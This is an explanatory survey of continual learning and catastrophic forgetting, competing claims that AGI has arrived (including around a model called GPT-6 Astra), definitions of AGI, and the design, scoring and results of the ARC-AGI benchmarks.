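Continual learning means continuing to learn from experience after deployment without losing what was learned before. Networks are bad at it because they store many skills in the same weights. This causes the catastrophic interference that the AI100 panel described, which Thomas calls catastrophic forgetting.

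A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results.

1. The old task is to return 2 when both inputs are 1. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 do this correctly.
2. The new task is to return 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The network returns 1, which is too low.
3. Training changes only w₁, because the second input is 0 and w₂ had no effect on the error. It raises w₁ to 3, and the new task now works.
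4. On the old task, the network now returns 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would handle both tasks. Training missed them because the old example was no longer there to produce an error. A language model has billions of weights and more room to keep skills apart, but the basic problem is the same. Training it on a company's invoices reduces its errors on invoices, but nothing in the procedure protects its ability to use French.

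Developers can prevent much of the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones. This works well when they update a model every few months, but it is awkward for learning from each conversation, because the model would have to retrain on a large sample of old examples for every small lesson.

### Context and notes as a substitute

Companies have mostly avoided the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged and relying on the context window and saved notes. This works for many jobs. For example, a model can follow a firm's style guide immediately after reading it, which most new employees can't do.

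Patel explained why he thinks this falls short in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for example by rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. The models were passable at these tasks from the start, but they didn't get better with practice as an employee would. He argued that people are useful largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements.

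He used teaching the saxophone as a comparison. A child blows into the instrument, hears how it sounds and adjusts. A teacher could instead dismiss each student after the first mistake, write down what went wrong, and give the notes to the next student, who had also never played. But no notes would be good enough for a beginner to read them and play well.

The comparison is most convincing for skills that are hard to put into words. It is weaker for office work, because much of that work already depends on documents and a language model does not start as a beginner. Someone who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words on each of 230 working days gets through about 4.6 million words a year, or some six million tokens. That is about six times what fits in the million-token context window Amodei relies on. The year would have to be condensed to fit, and the model would have to predict correctly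 which details would matter later.

In the Sutskever interview, Patel distinguished the amount of data models need from the difficulty of teaching them. A senior researcher can train a junior one by showing her some code and talking through a problem, without designing a series of automatically scored exercises. The two problems may have a common cause, but progress on one need not bring progress on the other, since a model could learn from very few examples and still forget them by the next day.

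Patel pointed out that if a machine could learn on the job, copies of it could learn every job in the economy at once and pool what they learned, which no employee can do. Sutskever thought that different companies' systems would specialise instead, though he admitted that this was an intuition and that Patel's argument was valid.

### Methods that keep changing the weights

Researchers have made some progress on updating models without damaging what they already know. Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, reported one of the clearest results in October 2025. They used a small language model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any given word. To teach it a new fact, they changed only the slots that the model used heavily for that fact and rarely for other text. They then tested the model on unrelated general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89%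 after ordinary training on the new facts, and by 71% after training with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small number of added weights. With the memory slots, it fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

In June 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications, and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards material that leads to better answers later. With this method, the model correctly answered 47% of questions about a passage without being able to refer back to it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model trained on one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

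Another approach is to train a model as it reads. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues described a three-billion-parameter model that adjusts some of its weights as it works through a long document. It predicted text about as well as a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times faster with 128,000 tokens of context, but it was much worse at retrieving a particular detail from the text. The weight changes also lasted only for that document, so the model did not build up experience over time.

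Commercial products already do a limited version of this. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a programming tool, said that several times a day it was retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. The model does learn after deployment, but only one narrow skill, with immediate feedback from an enormous number of users.

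These results suggest that engineers can reduce catastrophic forgetting, perhaps without a completely new kind of network. But they are still far from what Patel wants, because remembering a thousand facts is much easier than steadily improving at a whole job for six months while keeping every other skill.

Thomas doubts that better updating would be enough. He compares a language model to a pocket calculator because the model's architecture fixes the range of hypotheses it can represent, and training only selects among them. He thinks general intelligence requires a system that can enlarge that range itself. The argument is hard to apply in practice because a range defined by billions of weights is vast, and developers have been adding external memory and longer context windows, which Thomas accepts enlarge it. He doesn't identify a particular idea that a person can form and a large network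 could not represent.

### Safe Superintelligence and the model that learns as it reads

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and said it would have one product, a safe superintelligence. In 2025 he told Patel that SSI's ideas concerned generalization and that the company had made good progress, but he gave no details. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion but released no notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

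That month the chip company Nvidia announced an investment in SSI and a supply of new chips, which NVIDIA (2026) said would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", and The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quotes him as saying the research concerned overlooked aspects of how the brain works. Buying more compute is consistent with his criticism of scaling, because he had always said that a good idea would eventually need a large computer.

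Rumours of a model followed in August. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces them to a few sources. Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, had said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, then posted that he had access to a model that would be the most important release of the year, but did not name it. The commentator Andrew Curran passed on what he called an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

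On 26 August the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that SSI had apparently found a way to update a model's weights in real time while the model reads a document, without the loss of knowledge or of safety restraints that had spoiled earlier attempts. Globes relied on the opinions of unnamed experts and a post by a Toronto researcher about a model from an unnamed company. Sutskever said nothing. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* noted that, officially, nobody outside SSI knew how its system was built or trained, or when it would be ready.

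The report remains unconfirmed, and no public release seems to have followed. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* describes SSI's funding and goal as of 22 October 2026 but mentions no model, paper or test result from the company.

Nvidia's investment is better evidence than the rumours, because SSI let Nvidia see its secret research first. But Nvidia also sells chips to SSI, and Globes expected Nvidia to recover its investment that way. Updating weights while reading would not be a breakthrough in itself, since Tandon and colleagues had already published a method that does it. SSI would have to show that its model keeps what it learns for months, and that the learning doesn't damage its other abilities or its behaviour. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant whom Globes interviewed, worried that constant learning could change a model's behaviour in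 unexpected ways after its developers had finished testing it.

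## The view that general intelligence has already been reached

Sutskever and Sutton think machines still need a better way of learning. Some other researchers and technology executives think general intelligence is already here. If they are right, existing methods were enough, and AGI arrived less than eight years after Sutskever's 2018 talk. But they do not all mean the same thing by AGI, and some have not defined it.

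### The early case from language

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay declaring that AGI had arrived, citing language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still defends the claim. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because a user could ask them about almost anything.

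Agüera y Arcas also suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities. This isn't true of people, since someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still play chess and do mathematics. He thinks LLMs are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated.

Agüera y Arcas is probably right about breadth, but breadth alone is a low standard for AGI, because a model that answered every kind of question badly would still meet it. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies adopted it, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person and still learn better. Agüera y Arcas could accept that LLMs fail this standard for learning without giving up his claim about breadth.

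### The argument from human limits

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, made a stronger case by adding depth to breadth. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
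2. No individual knows everything, avoids all mistakes or can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery.
3. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same evidence should count for machines.
4. By that evidence, current LLMs do at least as well as many people whom everyone accepts as intelligent.
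5. Current LLMs therefore have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson, writing for their university. The first is holding an adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second is expert work, such as winning a gold medal in an academic olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues claim that LLMs have reached only the first two tiers.

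The second step of the argument is sound, and it rules out some definitions that researchers use. For example, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that AGI requires "optimal performance across a near-infinite spectrum of human-relevant tasks", a standard that no person meets.

But a machine might lack something that nearly every person has. Most people can't read Finnish or repair a gearbox, but almost all of them can remember what happened yesterday and learn a new job. If a machine can't do these things, pointing out that no person can do everything doesn't show that it has general intelligence. Chen and colleagues therefore need a separate reply for each missing ability. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy website, quotes several of these replies.

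Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that LLMs need too much data by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but learning speed matters more when people have to learn a new game every month, which is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence. They answer the complaint that LLMs don't set their own goals by saying that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if it gave accurate answers whenever someone asked, even if it never acted on its own initiative. That seems right, but such an oracle would not be AGI by OpenAI's definition, which requires a highly autonomous system. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the article for slipping from general intelligence to AGI, and the oracle is a case where the difference matters.

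The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the third step in the Daily Nous discussion. He argued that a large enough table of stored replies could in principle produce any typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He also thought it was reasonable to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person, because engineers have spent years training LLMs to produce the kind of text that intelligent people write. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but she should look harder if she knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

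Maudlin shows that behaviour and intelligence are different things, but he acknowledges that his lookup table would have to be larger than the visible universe. A real LLM is far too small to store a reply to every possible conversation, so when it answers a truly new question correctly, it must be doing more than looking up the answer. Maudlin's point about imitations is more useful in practice because it gives good reason to distrust success on questions that resemble the training data.

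### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In April he had said he was "70 to 80%" of the way there, and he expected a "jagged" AGI that even at its weakest could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

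OpenAI was more careful and made no formal claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted. Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less cautious. Three days after the launch, he wrote that "AGI has arrived" and mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such declaration of the year. Only the first came with a definition, and it was a modest one. R&D World reported that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral briefly and then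 dies away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. An agent could meet his definition with one lucky product, without being able to do most people's jobs.

Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) likewise found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test. This criticism is fair, because a claim that AGI exists can't be checked unless the speaker says what would make it false.

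Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* describes Marcus's own test, a list of ten criteria that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Marcus estimated that Astra met one or two of them. But some of the criteria, such as writing books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, are beyond nearly everyone, so Chen and colleagues could reasonably reply that most people would fail this test too. A different definition, which Marcus helped to write, supports him better.

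### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They tried to make this measurable by using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together.

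Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of ten points. A total of 100 counts as AGI. They divided each ability's points among narrower abilities, each with its own sample tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction (finding a hidden rule), two for understanding what other people know or believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. One adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which nobody explains the rule and the player learns only whether each move was right. GPT-5 scored seven for on-the-spot reasoning, losing two of the induction points and the adaptation point.

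| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Long documents, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
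| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost more points on long-term memory storage than on any other ability. The tasks are often very simple for a person, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Both models scored zero because they could not retain new experiences. But storage accounts for only 10 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, so a perfect storage score would have raised its total to 67 if nothing else changed.

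The total also depends on how much each ability counts. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed, partly because it was slow at tasks involving sound, images or a mouse pointer. Leaving out speed, vision and hearing would raise its score from 57% to 63%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would reduce it to zero, because GPT-5 scored zero on storage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits multiplication better than addition. They acknowledge that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% but had no storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

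Chen and colleagues' argument also applies to the pass mark. A score of 100 means mastery of everything tested, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than having a college degree. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for hearing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Memory loss is a harder case. In the Daily Nous discussion, David Duffy compared LLMs to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which can leave people unable to recall earlier conversations, and argued that they can still be generally intelligent. He is probably right, but someone with severe amnesia would struggle to learn a new job, so the comparison gives much more support to the claim that LLMs are intelligent than to the claim that they can replace workers.

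In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, also relies on the scores in the original paper. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but graders must make choices that affect the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open how to weight the abilities and treat memory. A model that saves notes to a file could answer many of the storage questions. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searches of stored documents as workarounds that hide a weakness, but a grader who accepted them might give a current model several more points.

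### Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, tried to avoid the yes-or-no question in 2023 by proposing levels of AGI. Their scheme rates how well a system performs and, separately, whether its abilities are narrow or general. General systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Like OpenAI's definition, the scheme classifies systems only by their results.

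The lowest of the five levels, "Emerging", means roughly matching an unskilled person. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo reached the Virtuoso level, but only as a narrow system. The general systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI".

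Under this scheme, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could say in 2023 that AGI had arrived, a critic could reply that it was only at the lowest level, and both could be right. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a criticism that the scheme recognises only two degrees of breadth, so it has no middle category for a system that can do 20 kinds of work but not nearly everything. The scheme is also hard to apply. Google DeepMind's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), concludes that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Astra surely beats the median skilled adult at mathematics and programming, but without such comparisons nobody can say confidently that it does so on most tasks.

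### GPT-6 Astra by four definitions

Whether Astra counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition. For paid work, Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. It needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels in unfamiliar puzzle games, but only with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Fried describes it formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board, drafting a tax return and helping to improve a result about prime numbers.

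| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Low to middling scores on tests of office work | Probably not met |
| Cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks on ten abilities | No official score; GPT-5 had 57% and no memory storage | Almost certainly not met |
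| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Learning new skills from about as little experience as a person | Few moves needed on new puzzles, but after an enormous amount of training | Unclear |
| Breadth comparable to a person (Chen and colleagues) | Strong performance in many fields, with gaps allowed | Expert-level work in mathematics, code and science, and competent work elsewhere | Met |

The economic verdict is the easiest to question, because people would not score 100% on those tests either. But the Charter doesn't exclude physical work such as nursing and plumbing, so Astra would have to be better than people at nearly all office work to make up for the physical work it can't do. Chollet's row has no clear verdict because he defined intelligence as a quantity and set no threshold for AGI.

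### Disagreements that a definition would not settle

Marcus and Chen could both accept every verdict in the table and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they could disagree about which row should count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree largely for this reason, since one is talking about breadth and the other about learning. Huang's viral app also conflicts with very little that Marcus believes about current models' abilities.

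Other disagreements would continue even if everyone used the same definition. People who accept the definition in OpenAI's Charter can still disagree about whether a score on simulated office tasks predicts performance in an actual office. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus argued after Astra's launch that good results on particular tests don't show that a system can cope generally. This disagreement is empirical, and employers can help resolve it by giving the system a job and checking its work.

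People who prefer the cognitive profile would still disagree about whether notes and context windows can substitute for built-in storage. The best test is to compare a model that uses them with a person in the same job over several months. If the model keeps up, the lack of built-in storage will matter much less than one would expect from its score of zero. If the model keeps repeating mistakes already recorded in its notes, Hendrycks and colleagues will be right to call these aids a workaround.

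Under Chollet's definition, the main dispute is over how to count what Astra learned before it played the puzzle games. It looks like a very slow learner if all its training text counts as practice, but a faster one than most people if that text counts as background knowledge and only its moves in the game count as practice.

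## Whether models can solve problems unlike those they were trained on

To test whether a model like Astra is flexible, researchers need problems it did not learn to solve in training. Such problems are hard to write and even harder to keep out of the next model's training.

### How training data leaks into a test

The simplest leak happens when test questions and answers appear online and a developer collects them with other web pages as training data. The model can then repeat those answers, as leading models may have done on SWE-bench Verified. Test designers can guard against this by keeping the questions private.

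Developers can prepare a model for a private test without seeing its questions. If a school sets the same ten kinds of question every year, a student can do well by practising thousands of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the ARC tests, describes how AI developers can do this on a far larger scale. A model invents puzzles in the style of the test and tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked, then repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, few of the private ones will differ much from something the model has practised.

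The Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not developers intended it. Part of its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC represents coloured grids as numbers, and the Foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC or which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. The model had almost certainly trained on a lot of ARC material. But ARC has published hundreds of practice puzzles, so this doesn't show that the model had seen the private ones or could solve them without reasoning.

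### One ARC puzzle, step by step

An ARC puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, show a puzzle with only two example pairs. Someone might solve it like this:

1. The first grid in each pair contains straight red lines. The second contains the same lines with cyan cells around them.
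2. The cyan cells form a diamond around each line, and the two halves of the diamond are mirror images.
3. A longer line has a larger diamond. On each side of a seven-cell line, there is a row of five cyan cells, then three, then one.
4. The new grid has red lines in other places, so the solver draws a diamond of the right size around each.

Every cell has to be correct, and the solver gets two attempts. The puzzle requires some idea of objects, symmetry and counting, but no words or facts about the world. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the rule for the diamonds does not help with the next one.

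### What the three versions demand

Most puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, need only one or two steps of this kind, and people solve them in about 30 seconds on average. Larger pretrained models made little progress on them, and in March 2026 language models that answered without reasoning still did poorly. Reasoning helped much more than model size. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% by making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which cost about $4,500 per puzzle.

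ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same grids with more complicated rules. Solutions typically combine more steps, and a rule may depend on context or on symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. People need about five minutes per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do, infer the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't matter.

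The Foundation published 25 of these games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and share few of their rules with the public ones. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both with half the code of two separate programs.

### How the Foundation scores ARC-AGI-3

The score for a level depends on how many moves the model needs:

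level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

If people typically need 10 moves and the model needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, the formula gives 1%, although the Foundation stops a model at five times the human number of moves. Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error almost worthless. A model that needs fewer moves than people gets a small bonus, which can offset a slow level elsewhere in the same game. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score.

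Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, needs twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It earns 1 + 2 + 3 + (4 × 0.25) = 7 points out of 15, or 47%. The overall score is the average across all the games.

The human figure for each level is roughly the median among players who completed it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

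### Results from 2025 and 2026

The average person scores well below 100% on all three versions of ARC-AGI. Vahdati and colleagues give averages of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on ARC-AGI-3's public games.

| Test | Date | Model | Score | Average person |
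|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | About 48% on the easier public games |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | As above |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% | As above |
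| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 99.9% | As above |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose suddenly. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and that GPT-5.6 Sol, released about three months later, scored 7.8%. Opus 5 then nearly quadrupled that score, and Astra doubled Opus 5's score. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting Astra's two scores on 28 October.

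### Why one model has two scores

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, so after each move Astra loses any plan it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the game record when it gets too long.

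OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In the official set-up, the model lost its reasoning after every move, and it lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. The effect was even stronger for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

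The gap therefore mostly reflects memory within a game, not hints about how to play. Chollet drew this distinction in July, ruling out software built for the test but accepting general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Harnesses built for the test can be very misleading. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

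The right score to use for Astra depends on the comparison. Its 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because they all use the same Standard harness. The popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% mixes two set-ups, since only Astra's score used the adapter. On the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%. The adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person keeps her train of thought from one move to the next. The lower score still reveals a weakness, since Astra often fails to write down what it will need later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with its own notes.

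### General problem-solving or practice at the format

Astra's results are hard to explain as memorized answers. The games in the official test are private, and with the adapter, Astra needed about half as many moves per level as people did. It also invented a compact notation for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of moves. In a separate trial that let it write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. The result is a small example of the explicit, symbolic world model that Marcus thought networks would need help to build.

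The other explanation is that companies trained their models for this kind of game. Opus 5 is the best-documented case, though the evidence is indirect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzles, and found that it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common game mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

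Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved broadly, but by much less than its ARC score suggested. OpenAI was studying the test closely in July, weeks before it released Astra. That is a reason to be suspicious, as Sutskever was about training shaped by tests, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

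Astra's runs were expensive too. The Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game, compared with about $342 for the best adapter run. The Foundation paid human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. But the cost of running these tests has fallen quickly before. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost per puzzle of scoring around 90% fell from about $4,500 to under $12 in a year, though largely because models made fewer attempts. High costs also give more reason to doubt that models can replace people than to doubt that they are flexible.

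The two readings are compatible. Practice at similar games can teach a model to explore, form a guess about the rules and test it, but it can't teach the rules of a private game. Astra seems to have a real ability to learn small games quickly, whether or not OpenAI trained it for that purpose. Whether this ability extends far beyond small games is uncertain, and the history of ARC gives some reason for doubt. Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about one year on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3, but they scored close to zero on each new version at first. A generally flexible model shouldn't have to start again whenever the format changes. Part of this pattern is artificial, though, because the Foundation designs each version to test what current models lack, and the Standard harness lowered some models' scores on ARC-AGI-3.

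### A survey that rejected scaling

In March 2026, Vahdati and colleagues reviewed 82 approaches to ARC and concluded that AGI "requires architectural innovations beyond scaling current paradigms". Their main evidence was that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They inferred that all current methods are fundamentally unable to combine several simple steps, and claimed that people have no such difficulty.

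Later results undermine this argument. By July, Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a fall of only 7%. The survey already included an exception, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which fell by just 12%. The claim about people also relies on the wrong figure, the 100% they score when a puzzle counts as solved if anyone solves it. The average person's score falls from 76% to 60%, or by 21%, which is more than Gemini's fall and not much less than the 26% fall for Opus 4.6.

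Vahdati and colleagues also calculated that each tenfold increase in cost added about 15 points on ARC-AGI-1, and argued that this made human-level scores prohibitively expensive. But the calculation compared systems available at the time, so it couldn't show how much cheaper later models would be. By July, GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on both tests at a cost per puzzle that Alberto described as negligible.

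Their conclusion could still be right. Companies keep the designs of their leading models secret, so an unannounced change of architecture might have helped, although there is no public evidence of one. Small systems also support the claim that clever methods can replace a lot of compute. One network with only 7 million weights scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a program with no neural network solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard. But none of these systems scored close to the large models, so ARC results don't support the claim that scaling had reached its limit.

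### Chollet's view in 2026

Chollet was still sceptical of scale in a post of 4 February, which Vahdati and colleagues reprint. He wrote that AGI "won't come from larger models that cram more and more specific knowledge", and expected it to come from finding rules that let a system grow and adapt its own architecture.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper accepts that reasoning models have some ability to solve new problems. But it argues that they reason well only where their training covers the subject and a program can check the answers, whereas people can reason about subjects they know little about. If so, companies can automate one field after another, but people will still have to collect the knowledge and build the checking programs for each one.

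Both statements came before Astra. Chollet was one of the early reviewers of ARC Prize's September assessment. In it, ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization, and admits it had expected the number of moves to keep separating people from machines. It doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is much messier. This fits Chollet's position, since he never treated passing ARC as proof of AGI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted his harsher remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Although it was reprinted in October, the remark comes from an old podcast and is a poor guide to what he thinks now.

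### Unsolved problems in mathematics

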